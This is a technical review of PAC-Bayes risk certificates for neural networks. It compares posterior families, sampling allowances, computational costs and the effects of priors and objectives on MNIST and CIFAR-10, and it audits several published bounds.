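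Outside PAC-Bayes, flows over weights are used mostly in low dimensions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) follows a 2022 proposal by Kristiadi and colleagues, which fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights and then refines it with a flow. The same construction could support a PAC-Bayes certificate if the earlier layers were trained on separate data. For a network like the MNIST ones above, the flow would have to handle only a few thousand weights.

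## Turning a trained posterior into a valid certificate

Training produces a posterior, and the certificate comes from a separate calculation afterwards:

1. Fix the posterior Q and the prior P for good.
2. Compute KL(Q‖P), or an upper limit on it.
3. Draw fresh weight vectors from Q and use their average training error to find an upper limit on L̂(Q).
4. Put both numbers into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, invert it, and add up the probabilities that any step fails.

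An error that makes the result too high only loosens the certificate, but one that makes it too low invalidates the certificate. A reader can't tell from the final number whether either error has occurred.

### What may depend on the data

The bound holds for every Q simultaneously. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma et al., 2021) points out that it therefore remains valid when one chooses Q by minimising it. This means one can use the training data to choose the posterior's mean, covariance, eigenbasis, rank and flow parameters, and any number of failed attempts along the way doesn't invalidate the bound.

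The prior must not depend on the data used to compute the certificate, so its mean can be either the random initialisation or the result of training on separate data. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior on half of the data, they still trained the posterior on all of it, but computed the certificate only on the other half. For MNIST, the n in the bound is then 30,000, and the training error must be computed on those same 30,000 images.

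It is easy to break this rule by accident with a rotated posterior. An isotropic prior is the same in every basis, so the posterior's axes may follow the Hessian of the training loss. A prior with different variances along those axes depends on the training data and is therefore invalid. The prior variances that Pitas fitted as a sanity check are invalid for the same reason.

Strictly, the rule also covers everything that turns weights into predictions. Standardising the images with averages from the certifying data, or using batch-normalisation statistics computed on that data, turns a fixed prior over weights into a data-dependent prior over predictors. Constants computed from separate data avoid the problem.

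### Paying for the prior's variance

The prior's variance is the usual exception, because a union bound lets the analyst choose it after seeing the data. The analyst lists candidate priors in advance and gives the j-th a share aⱼ of the failure probability δ, where the shares sum to at most 1. The bound for prior j then fails with probability at most aⱼδ, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Choosing prior j adds ln(1/aⱼ) nats to the KL term.

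Dziugaite and Roy gave the j-th variance on their grid the share 6/(π²j²). These shares sum to 1 over all positive integers j, and the 12 nats mentioned earlier correspond to j ≈ 370.

Huang and colleagues did not round their final variance to the grid, stating that this hardly affects the bound. They are right that the effect is small, since the nearest grid point is at most about 0.5% away and, for 477,010 weights, moving the variance that far from its best value adds about 3 nats. A strict certificate would still need the rounding, because the union bound covers only variances on the grid.

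A union bound over a short list of prior settings loosens the certificate by a negligible amount. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) explores prior standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08 and does not mention a union bound. If 100 values were tried, the correction would be 4.6 nats. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of their bound. Settings that affect only the posterior, such as its learning rate, need no correction.

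However, the union bound penalty is too large if every weight has its own prior variance. With just two options per weight, there are 2^477,010 possible priors, and choosing among them adds about 330,000 nats to the complexity term.

### Estimating the training error

L̂(Q) is an average over infinitely many weight vectors. Langford and Caruana's solution is to draw m independent weight vectors from Q and average their training errors to get L̂ₘ. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

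$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_m\,\|\,\hat L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}.$$

Writing kl⁻¹(q, c) for the kl inversion and applying it twice gives the certificate:

$$L(Q)\le\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\!\Big(\hat L_m,\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{m}\Big),\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The table uses a measured training error of 6% and δ′ = 0.01. The last column also uses the KL term of 6,000 nats, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05 from the first worked example.

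| Weight draws | Upper limit on training error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 26.5% |
| 10,000 | 6.8% | 23.6% |
| 150,000 | 6.2% | 22.6% |
| No sampling error | 6.0% | 22.3% |

Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 draws from the posterior in 2017, and García-Pérez and colleagues still used that many in 2025. With only 1,000 draws, the allowance for sampling error would cancel most of the gain that any richer posterior has achieved on MNIST.

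The allowance is so large because the inequality covers the worst case, in which each drawn network gets either every image right or every image wrong. In practice, the training errors of networks drawn from a posterior vary much less. If their standard deviation is one percentage point, the standard error with 1,000 draws is 0.03 points, but the inequality allows for 2.8. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the measured spread, would give 6.2% with only 10,000 draws.

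The worst case also means that testing every draw on every image does not improve the guarantee. Testing each drawn network on a single random training image gives a result of 0 or 1 with average L̂(Q), so the same inequality applies with 150,000 image tests instead of 9 billion. *A Note on the Efficient Evaluation of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Biggs, 2022) presents a general method with savings of this order.

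The certificate must also account for selection among runs. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran a grid of settings and kept the run with the best certificate, which favours runs with lucky draws. To correct for this, one can draw new weights for the selected run or divide δ′ by the number of runs. For 600 runs with 150,000 draws each, dividing δ′ raises the 6.2% to 6.3%.

### The KL term of a flow

With a Gaussian prior, the KL term is exact for all the structured Gaussian posteriors described earlier (Kronecker, rotated and low-rank) and for factorised weights with Gaussian factors.

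A flow's KL term is usually estimated from samples, and if the estimate is too low, the certificate is too low as well. In the worked example, underestimating the KL term by 600 nats, or 0.01 nats per training example, would lower the certificate by about one percentage point.

Huang and colleagues recognised the problem and proved a theorem about the sampling error. Rescale the weights so that the prior is a standard Gaussian, and let g be the map from noise to rescaled weights. For a volume-preserving flow the log-determinant is a known constant, so the only unknown is the average of X = ½‖g(ε)‖². Suppose that g is Lipschitz with constant L₀, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two noise vectors by more than a factor of L₀. The average X̄ over m independent draws then satisfies

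$$\Pr\big(\bar X-\mathbb E[X]>t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{mt^2}{2(4C^2+Ct)}\right),\qquad C=\left(3L_0^2+L_0\,\frac{\sqrt d+\|g^{-1}(0)\|}{\sqrt{2\ln2}}\right)^2.$$

The simplest test is the identity map, which has L₀ = 1 and g⁻¹(0) = 0 and leaves the posterior equal to the prior. With 477,010 weights and biases, C = (3 + 586.6)², or about 348,000. For a slack of 0.01 per example, t is 600 nats, and a failure probability of 0.01 requires 12.4 million draws.

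The true sampling error is far smaller. For the identity map, 2X has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so the standard deviation of X is √(d/2), or 488 nats. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 15.4 nats, or 0.0003 per example. The theorem is loose because C depends on the size of X, which averages 239,000 nats, rather than its spread. The required number of draws also grows roughly as the fourth power of L₀, so a flow with L₀ = 10 would need about 150 billion draws.

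The theorem has another problem, which is that it covers the harmless tail. It limits the probability that the estimate is too *high*, whereas a certificate needs a limit on the probability that it is too low. This is easy to repair. Since X is never negative and e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0, the usual exponential-moment argument gives

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb E[X]-\bar X>t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{mt^2}{2\,\mathbb E[X^2]}\right).$$

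The proof by Huang and colleagues already contains the inequality E[X²] ≤ 4C², so the corrected theorem again requires about 12.4 million draws.

The same Lipschitz assumption supports a much tighter bound. Join the m outputs g(ε₁), …, g(εₘ) into one long vector and let R be its length. R is a Lipschitz function of the joined noise, with the same constant L₀. By the standard concentration inequality for Gaussian noise, R falls more than L₀√(2 ln(1/δ″)) below its mean with probability at most δ″, and its variance is at most L₀². Since E[X] = E[R²]/2m, with probability at least 1 − δ″,

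$$\mathbb E[X]\le\frac{\big(R+L_0\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta'')}\big)^2+L_0^2}{2m}.$$

For the identity map and δ″ = 0.01, 1,000 draws now require an allowance of 66 nats, or 0.0011 per example. An allowance of 600 nats requires 13 draws instead of 12.4 million. With L₀ = 10 and weights of similar size, 100,000 draws would bring the allowance back to 66 nats. The certificate still requires a proven value of L₀ for the trained flow. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the flow's successive maps gives a valid value, but it may be very pessimistic.

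### What the published flow certificates contain

The certificates that Huang and colleagues published for flows use a plain estimate of the KL term. Their 96.5% confidence allows a failure probability of 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.01 for the estimate of the training error, as in Dziugaite and Roy's procedure, but none for error in the KL estimate.

The reported results confirm that the flow's certificates contain no extra allowance. Each row's training error and certificate determine the total number of nats in its bound. With one hidden layer, subtracting the reported KL term from this total leaves 286 nats for the flow, and 288 and 299 for the two Gaussian posteriors trained on the same objective. With two hidden layers, it leaves 315 nats for the flow and 331 for each Gaussian. The Gaussian KL terms are exact and need no allowance, and the flow's remainders are no larger than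 the Gaussians'. With 1,000 draws, the theorem's allowance would have added about 68,000 nats, making the bounds vacuous.

Because of this omission, the 20.41% is strictly an estimate of a certificate, but the difference probably matters little in practice. The average of p(w)/q(w) over draws from Q is exactly 1, so if ln q(w)/p(w) is roughly normal, its variance is about twice the KL term. For the flow with a KL term of 4,725 nats, this gives a standard deviation of 97 nats per draw and a standard error of 3 nats with 1,000 draws. Huang and colleagues do not report how many draws they used, but with 1,000 or more, the 20.41% would probably be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

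The bound for a single drawn network, described earlier for neural controllers, avoids the estimate altogether.

### Samples from a Markov chain

Langford and Caruana's inequality requires independent draws from Q. As Ujváry and colleagues acknowledge, thinning a Markov chain guarantees only uncorrelated samples, which need not be independent.

Suppose that Q gives equal probability to two separate regions of weight space, with training errors of 0% and 12%, and that a chain never leaves the region where it starts. The samples within a chain may show no correlation, yet half of the chains started at random from Q would give an error estimate of 0% instead of the true average of 6%. With four such chains, the probability that all start in the better region is still 1 in 16, far above a δ′ of 0.01, and running the chains for longer would not reduce it.

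Running a new chain for every draw makes the draws independent. Each end point is an exact draw from the distribution the algorithm produces after a fixed number of steps. That distribution only approximates the Gibbs posterior, and nobody can compute its density, so its KL term is unknown. Thermodynamic integration gives the KL term of the Gibbs posterior, not of the distribution being sampled.

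*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) notes that earlier bounds for Gibbs posteriors were impossible to compute. In its experiments, all but one of the bounds became loose as the Gibbs posterior concentrated.

### The predictor that the certificate covers

People usually want to deploy the network at the posterior's mean or a majority vote over many draws, not the randomised predictor. A vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error is at most 2L(Q). A certificate of 22.3% for the randomised predictor therefore guarantees only that the vote's error is at most 44.6%, although the vote usually makes fewer mistakes than the randomised predictor.

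*A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) handles a single network h by splitting the inputs into those it gets wrong and those it gets right. If the randomised predictor's error is a on the first group and b on the second, then L(Q) = a·L(h) + b·(1 − L(h)), and therefore

$$L(h)=\frac{L(Q)-b}{a-b}.$$

The method bounds L(Q), a and b separately. When h makes no mistakes on the training data, there are no examples for estimating a, and the method has to use a trivial value. This is common for networks trained in the ordinary way.

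### A checklist for published certificates

1. Find out which predictor the certificate covers, and compare it with that predictor's test error.

2. Check the loss. For one MNIST network, García-Pérez and colleagues report a certificate of 0.167 for scaled cross-entropy and 0.335 for classification error.

3. Check that n counts only independent examples that played no part in choosing the prior. Augmented copies of an image do not count.

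4. Trace the prior's mean, variances and axes to their origin. Any choice made after seeing the certifying data has to come from a list fixed beforehand, and the bound has to include its cost. The same applies to β in Catoni's bound.

5. See whether the KL term is exact. If it comes from samples, look for an allowance against *under*estimation and for the number of draws.

6. Make sure that the KL term and the training error belong to the same distribution. Louizos and Welling's cap on the noise breaks this condition.

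7. Look for the number of weight draws, whether they were independent, and whether the authors drew them after choosing the final posterior. An uncorrected average over 1,000 draws omits an allowance of up to several percentage points.

8. Add up the failure probabilities. García-Pérez and colleagues state a confidence of 97.5%, but they also estimate the training error from samples. If that step has the usual failure probability of 0.01, the total confidence is 96.5%.

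9. Recompute the certificate from the reported training error, KL term and n. If the published figure is lower than the kl inversion allows, at least one of the numbers is wrong, as with the misprinted 18.9% mentioned earlier.

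## What each family costs to store, train and certify

A posterior has to fit in memory. Training requires a draw from it at every step, and the certificate requires up to 150,000 more. This section compares the families on one network, an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, 600 hidden units and 10 outputs, for a total of 477,010 weights and biases. Huang and colleagues certified several posteriors for a network of this shape, as did Wu and colleagues in *Dissecting Hessian* (2020).

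### Storage and operation counts

Each multiplication or addition counts as one operation, and each number takes 32 bits to store. Running the network takes 0.95 million operations on one image and 57 billion on all 60,000 training images. A current GPU can sustain roughly 10 trillion operations a second on large matrix products, and the time estimates below assume that speed.

In the table, "sum" means adding one logarithm per random parameter, which takes almost no time. Huang and colleagues do not report the size of their flows, so the Kronecker flow in the table uses one autoregressive map per side, with a hidden layer as wide as its input. The factorised posterior has rank 25 in the first layer and leaves the small second layer unfactorised.

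| Posterior | Numbers stored | Memory | Operations per draw | Log-determinant | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.95 million | 3.8 MB | 1 million | sum | exact |
| Full covariance | 114 billion | 455 GB | 230 billion | 4 × 10¹⁶ operations to factorise, then a sum | exact |
| Separate full covariance for each neuron's inputs | 187 million | 750 MB | 370 million | 10¹¹ operations to factorise, then a sum | exact |
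| Kronecker with a scale for each weight | 1.6 million | 6.5 MB | 1.3 billion | sum | exact |
| Rotated to Kronecker eigenvectors | 2.3 million | 9.2 MB | 1.3 billion | sum | exact |
| Low-rank inverse covariance, 10 directions | 5.7 million | 23 MB | 20 million | 50 million operations | exact |
| Low-rank inverse covariance, 2,429 directions | 1.2 billion | 4.6 GB | 4.6 billion | 2.8 trillion operations | exact |
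| Factorised weights, rank 25 | 0.08 million | 0.3 MB | 24 million | sum | exact for a Gaussian prior on the factors |
| Kronecker flow | 3.6 million | 14 MB | 2.6 billion | sum | estimated from draws |
| 16 planar maps over all weights | 16 million | 65 MB | 30 million | 15 million operations | estimated from draws |

Memory is the main obstacle to a full covariance. Its triangular factor would fill five of the 95 GB cards that Toure and Stephens used. Training the factor by gradient descent needs about four times as much memory, or 1.8 TB, because Adam, the usual optimiser, stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter. Computation is less of a problem, since factorising the matrix once would take about an hour. A large machine could therefore calculate a full covariance from the curvature once, but not at every training step.

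Full covariance matrices are practical for small groups of weights. The block-diagonal posterior that Pitas used gives every neuron in a layer the same covariance over its incoming weights. Giving each neuron its own covariance would need 750 MB, take no more operations per draw than sharing one, and include every diagonal Gaussian as a special case. Calculating the blocks takes about 2 × 10¹³ operations, or a couple of seconds. A full covariance for a posterior that puts noise only on the last layer has 18 million entries and fits in 72 MB.

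A Kronecker-structured posterior takes little memory, since the two mixing matrices for the first layer have only about half a million entries, but drawing from it takes a lot of computation. For a layer with m neurons and n inputs, mixing the rows and columns of the noise takes 2mn(m + n) operations, as much as running the layer on m + n examples, or 1,384 images for the first layer here. If training uses batches of 100 images, the draw takes more than ten times as much arithmetic as running the network.

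During certification, drawing from the Kronecker posterior adds only 2% to the work when each draw is tested on all 60,000 images. Testing 150,000 draws this way takes 8.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or about 14 minutes, for either a diagonal or a Kronecker posterior. Testing each draw on a single random image is faster. It takes about 20 seconds for the Kronecker posterior, nearly all of it spent generating weights.

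For a flow, both the KL term and the training error must be estimated from random draws, but the same draws can be used for both. The failure probabilities of the two estimates are added in the certificate, which is valid even if the estimates are dependent.

A low-rank posterior with ten directions takes little memory and computation to store, train and certify, but ten is probably too few. The row with 2,429 uses the number of directions that Yang and colleagues found sharp enough to matter in a somewhat larger MNIST network. That posterior fits on one GPU, and computing its log-determinant takes about 0.3 seconds. A certificate needs that calculation only once, but repeating it at each of 180,000 training steps would take 14 hours.

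### Gradient noise and the tricks that reduce it

Size is not the only thing that slows training. The gradient of the bound is itself random, because each step estimates it from a few images and usually a single draw of the weights. Take one entry of the gradient. Let v be its variance for a single image and c the covariance between its values for two different images. For a batch of B images, the variance of the average is

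$$\frac vB+\Big(1-\frac1B\Big)c.$$

A larger batch shrinks only the first term. When all the images share one draw of the weights, they also share its errors, so c is usually positive and the noise never falls below c. With a separate draw for each image, c is zero and the noise falls as 1/B. Drawing 477,010 weights separately for every image would be slow, but two tricks achieve nearly the same result for independent weights.

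Local reparameterisation, which Kingma, Salimans and Welling introduced in 2015, draws the noise in a layer's outputs instead of its weights. For an input a, output i has mean Σⱼ Mᵢⱼaⱼ and variance Σⱼ sᵢⱼaⱼ², where Mᵢⱼ and sᵢⱼ are the mean and variance of each weight. This requires drawing 600 outputs for each image instead of 470,400 weights.

Flipout, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2018, draws one noise matrix for the batch, then flips the signs of random rows and columns separately for each image. These flips preserve the distribution of independent Gaussian noise but not of correlated noise. Flipping the noise on only one of two weights reverses their correlation, so the correlation averages to zero over many random flips. In the earlier example of two weights that matter only through their sum, applying Flipout directly to noise with correlation −0.9 would raise the average loss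 term from 0.90 to 9.00 nats. The optimiser would be training a diagonal posterior, but the KL term would still include the penalty for the correlation.

Linear Kronecker posteriors can keep both tricks, because they are built from independent noise. One applies the trick before the mixing. For W = M + A(E∘S)B, the outputs for an input a have the same distribution as

$$Ma+A\,(\tau\circ\xi),\qquad \tau_i^2=\sum_jS_{ij}^2\,(Ba)_j^2,$$

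where ξ is a vector of 600 fresh standard Gaussian numbers. This takes 4.6 million operations per image for the whole network, about five times an ordinary run. For batches of fewer than about 360 images, that is less work than one shared draw of the weights, and the gradient is less noisy as well. The same formula covers posteriors rotated to Kronecker eigenvectors. It is exact for fully connected layers but not for convolutional ones, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image.

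Other families benefit less. For a covariance of the form D + VVᵀ, one can draw the r shared random numbers separately for each image and treat the weights as independent given those numbers, but this adds r matrix products per layer. A low-rank inverse covariance has no equally simple method, because its noise is correlated across layers. A Kronecker flow transforms the noise nonlinearly before it reaches the layer, so the outputs are no longer Gaussian, and drawing separate noise for each image would require running the whole flow for each image.

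### Instability and repeated runs

Correlated posteriors can also fail numerically. The gradient of ln|det A| is the inverse transpose of A, whose entries become very large when A is nearly singular. Huang and colleagues note that standard software then switches to a singular value decomposition, which is slower. Their unit-triangular matrices avoid the problem because the determinant is always 1.

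That repair doesn't always make training stable. Their simplest Kronecker posterior, which has diagonal factors, diverged on the first five classes of CIFAR-10, and they left it out of the results. They also used different settings for different families. When training VGG-16 as an ordinary Bayesian network, for example, they multiplied the KL term by 0.5 for the diagonal posterior and the flow but by 0.1 for the two linear Kronecker forms. The published comparisons therefore reflect differences in tuning as well as in family.

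A strong KL penalty early in training can stop the network from learning at all. To avoid this, Toure and Stephens trained their Transformer for two epochs without the penalty, then raised it to its full weight by the fourth. They describe such a schedule as crucial in deeper networks. Any schedule can be used, because the certificate depends only on the final posterior.

Diagonal posteriors can fail in a similar way. García-Pérez and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with three objectives, and two of them left the posterior at the prior, with a KL term of zero and an error no better than guessing. In one set of MNIST experiments with ten random seeds, two standard deviations of the certificate was 0.5 or 0.6 percentage points for two objectives and 2.1 points for the third. A single run per family therefore can't establish a gain of half a point.

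Each extra setting to tune multiplies the number of combinations to try. The prior's variance and the weight λ (or β in Catoni's bound) both affect the best posterior, and a grid of 20 values for each gives 400 combinations. If the posterior comes from a formula, all 400 can share one curvature calculation. SLANG or a flow would need separate training for each combination, which adds up to a day or more even at a few minutes each.

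Huang and colleagues avoided the grid by adjusting the prior's variance and β during training, so one run of 300 passes produced one certificate. This takes far less computation, but the result depends on a single optimisation path. García-Pérez and colleagues used an intermediate approach, with a separate run for each prior variance.

### Reported running times

Pitas gives the most detailed timings for PAC-Bayes experiments. The correlated posterior took him 25 to 33 hours per dataset on an NVIDIA GTX 1080, for 400 settings with 1,000 weight draws each. At the upper end, that is about five minutes per setting and 0.3 seconds per draw.

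The correlations can account for very little of the measured time. Running the network on 50,000 images takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, and drawing the correlated weights adds only a percent or two. Even at a modest trillion operations a second, drawing the weights and testing the network would take about 0.03 seconds, a tenth of the measured time. Software overhead and data transfer probably account for most of the rest.

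In Pitas's experiments, the diagonal posterior with calculated variances also took 33 hours, with only 100 draws per setting. The isotropic posteriors took 14 hours, and the trained diagonal posterior took 11 on an older card, a Tesla K40c. These differences reflect grid sizes, numbers of draws and hardware, so one can't use them to rank the families. Pitas also estimated that 10,000 draws per setting would take weeks, which agrees with the measured rate, since ten times 33 hours is about two weeks.

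Toure and Stephens ran a more controlled comparison on a small Transformer that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. These are the results for one run of each model on an H100 GPU:

| Model | Parameters | Peak memory | Time for 25 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9.92 million | 505 MB | 4.18 s |
| Factorised posterior | 1.47 million | 358 MB | 5.88 s |
| Diagonal posterior | 19.84 million | 721 MB | 6.45 s |

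In the paper, an epoch is a block of 25 steps, whereas a full pass over the data takes about 1,050. The factorised posterior has 13 times fewer parameters than the diagonal one, but it needs half the memory and takes only 9% less time. Activations and other fixed overheads don't shrink with the rank. Across seven rank settings, the parameter count rose by a factor of 7.7 but the time by only 1.18. The largest model took 5.95 seconds, less than the 6.29 seconds for the next largest, so random variation between runs may account for much of the 0.57-second gap between the factorised and diagonal posteriors.

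The factorised posterior is faster by a wider margin in full training runs, taking 8.2 minutes against 23.1. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, because at the benchmark's speed 8.2 minutes would cover only two passes over the data, fewer than the early-stopping rule allows. The benchmark must therefore include overhead that ordinary training avoids. The models may also have made different numbers of passes before stopping early. On a small hospital-mortality network, the factorised posterior took 532 seconds and the diagonal one 502, even though the factorised posterior has 70% fewer parameters. Toure and Stephens attribute this to its two sampling steps and two smaller matrix products, which use a GPU less efficiently than one large product.

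The same paper reports that SWAG stored 208 million numbers for the Transformer, or 21 for each weight of the ordinary network. SWAG builds a Gaussian with a diagonal-plus-low-rank covariance from snapshots of the weights during training.

Certifying a model of this kind could take much longer than training it. With the factorised posterior, 100 draws on 872 sentences took 31 to 34 seconds, depending on the rank. Unless many draws could be processed together, 150,000 would take at least 13 hours at that rate, compared with 8 minutes for training.

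In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues reported that each run with a diagonal posterior made 100 passes over the data and took a few minutes on one RTX 4090. They used 150,000 sampled networks for their certificates, but do not state whether the few minutes include this step. For flows, the only evidence on speed is a remark by Huang and colleagues that block autoregressive flows, the more flexible kind they tried, were much slower to sample from and performed about the same. They give no running times for any family.

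### How much certificate the extra work buys

The clearest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who tested three versions of the posterior that differ in how much computation goes into its basis. One keeps the basis fixed, one updates it, and the third updates it but saves time by approximating the output factor directly from the network's weight matrices.

| Network and task | Diagonal | Fixed basis | Approximate updates | Full updates |
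|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hidden units, two classes | 15.4% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| 600 hidden units, ten classes | 28.7% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 21.3% |
| Two layers of 200, ten classes | 41.7% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 21.5% |

The approximate updates achieved more than four-fifths of the full gain in the two networks with a single layer of 600 hidden units. They were no better than the fixed basis in the ten-class network with two hidden layers. Depth alone doesn't explain this, because they clearly beat the fixed basis in two-class networks with two hidden layers (for example, 15.0% against 17.1% with 600 units in each layer).

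Wu and colleagues give no running times in their main text, but one can estimate how much computation an update takes for the reference network. The first layer's input factor depends only on the images, so it never changes. Recalculating the other factors on all 60,000 images takes about 2.4 × 10¹¹ operations, as much as one and a half passes of ordinary training. Most of this goes into the first layer's output factor, which the approximate version replaces with a formula. A few dozen full updates are therefore feasible on MNIST, and the extra percentage point over the approximate version seems worth the added computation.

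Huang and colleagues reached 23.8% with a diagonal posterior for the same layer sizes, which is slightly better than the result with the fixed basis. Someone with limited time may therefore gain as much from optimising the diagonal posterior properly as from a single change of basis.

We can compare the certificates for Huang and colleagues' own posterior families with the estimated arithmetic each family requires. We assume that each posterior trains for 300 epochs in batches of 100 images, with one draw shared across each batch, and that the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass.

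| Posterior | Training operations | Time at 10¹³ per second | Best certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 seconds | 23.8% |
| Kronecker with a scale for each weight | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 minutes | 21.7% |
| Kronecker flow | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 minutes | 20.4% |

Real training would take several times longer, because small matrix operations leave much of a GPU idle. Even so, training the correlated posteriors takes less arithmetic than testing 150,000 draws on every image, so computation is a weak reason to prefer a diagonal posterior on a network of this size. Tuning and repeated runs take more work, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many tuning trials or repeated runs each family needed.

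The other papers give less basis for comparing the families' costs. Toure and Stephens measured time and memory carefully but computed no valid certificate for the models they timed. García-Pérez and colleagues certified only diagonal posteriors. Pitas reports bounds and times for several families, but with different numbers of draws and on two different GPUs.

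## When a better prior, inequality or smaller model helps more

Richer posterior families have lowered certificates on ten-class MNIST by about three percentage points for fully connected networks and by less than one for a convolutional network, compared with a well-trained diagonal posterior. Changing the objective, network or prior has often lowered certificates by ten points or more, with little extra computation.

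### The training objective

García-Pérez and colleagues kept the diagonal posterior and the data-free prior and changed only the training objective. They computed all their certificates by inverting the kl bound, so a tighter inequality could help only by leading training to a better posterior.

Write p for the training error, c for the complexity term and q for the certificate. Differentiating kl(p‖q) = c gives the gradient of the certificate itself:

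$$\nabla q=\frac{\beta\,\nabla p+\nabla c}{\frac{1-p}{1-q}-\frac pq},\qquad \beta=\ln\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}.$$

Here β is the rate at which the bound trades off training error against complexity. In the first worked example, with p = 6% and q = 22.3%, β is 1.5, which gives the earlier figure of 900 nats per percentage point. For the λ bound with its best λ, β is only 0.8, the same kind of mismatch as in the flow experiments.

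The surrogate loss distorts the exchange rate too. The networks trained on a scaled cross-entropy, and their classification error was about 3.5 times as large, in a nearly linear relationship. García-Pérez and colleagues therefore multiplied the gradient of the cross-entropy by this ratio, which they estimated from running averages. In a last step, they also tuned a multiplier on the KL term. These are the resulting MNIST certificates:

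| Objective | Cross-entropy unchanged | Rescaled to classification error | With a tuned KL multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bound (the λ bound at its best λ) | 42.5% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| New explicit bound, p + c + √(2pc) | 33.5% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Inverted kl bound | 35.6% | 32.5% | 31.5% |

All three objectives reach the same certificate when the multiplier on the KL term is tuned. The choice of inequality mattered only because it set the weight of the KL term relative to the empirical loss, and a few extra runs are enough to tune that weight directly, without a union bound.

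These figures aren't comparable with those of other papers. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already reached 31.6% with the quadratic objective for a network of the same description, so the drop from 42.5% may be due more to a weak baseline than to the new method. Huang and colleagues certified a diagonal posterior at 25.9% for two hidden layers of 600 units, but they trained for three times as many passes and adjusted the prior's variance during training. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% is for two classes, where random guessing is wrong 50% of the time instead of 90%.

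### The network

On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained a risk certificate of 73.8% for a four-layer convolutional network with 9,946 parameters using the inverted kl objective, and 84.1% using the quadratic objective. They describe these as the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but that is true only for data-free priors, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had obtained much lower certificates with priors trained on part of the data.

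A network with 315,722 parameters had a certificate of 75.8%. Its training error was slightly lower than that of a network 32 times smaller (57.6% against 58.7%), but its KL term was higher, at about 3,850 nats against 2,550. García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the weakness of PAC-Bayes bounds to a KL term that scales with the number of parameters, but in their experiment, 32 times as many parameters increased the KL term by only about half. Larger networks failed because training left the posterior at the prior.

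A full covariance matrix for the smallest network would have 49 million distinct entries and fit in 200 MB. García-Pérez and colleagues tested only diagonal posteriors, so it is unknown how far modelling correlations could reduce the 2,550 nats.

An architecture that suits the data can help more than a smaller network of the same type. In Huang and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the convolutional LeNet-5 with a diagonal posterior had a risk certificate about half that of a fully connected network with the best flow posterior.

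### A prior trained on part of the data

Moving the prior's centre from zero to the random initialisation can make a vacuous bound non-vacuous. Training the centre improves the bound much more. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on part of the data, using dropout because the prior overfits easily. They centred the prior on the trained weights and started the posterior there too, then computed the posterior's bound on the examples that the prior had not seen.

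Centring the prior on a good solution reduces both parts of the KL term. The posterior's mean then moves only a short distance from the prior's, so the prior can be narrow and the posterior can keep nearly the same variances.

The table gives their results with diagonal posteriors. Each row uses the objective that gave the lowest certificate. The last column is the test error of the single network at the prior's mean.

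| Network | Data used for the prior | KL/n | Certificate | Test error | Prior's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 0.1383 | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 0.0010 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 0.0035 | 29.0% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 0.0007 | 19.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 0.0003 | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

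The 15-layer network has about 13 million parameters, yet its KL term in the last row is at most 15 nats.

The certificates with trained priors appear slightly too low. In the last row, n should be the 15,000 images not used to train the prior, but the published training error and KL term give a certificate of 16.7% only if n is 50,000. With 15,000, the certificate would be 17.1%, or 17.6% if the reported KL/n was also computed with 50,000. The correction is small and does not change the comparison with data-free priors.

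García-Pérez and colleagues avoid such priors because on harder tasks the method becomes "equivalent to a train-test split pipeline" with added complexity. In the last two columns of the table, the posterior predicts barely better than the prior, which supports their view. One could stop after training the prior and test its mean network on the remaining 15,000 images. If it got 14.9% of them wrong, a standard test-set bound would guarantee an error of at most 15.7% with the same confidence. This bound is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate and applies to a single deterministic network.

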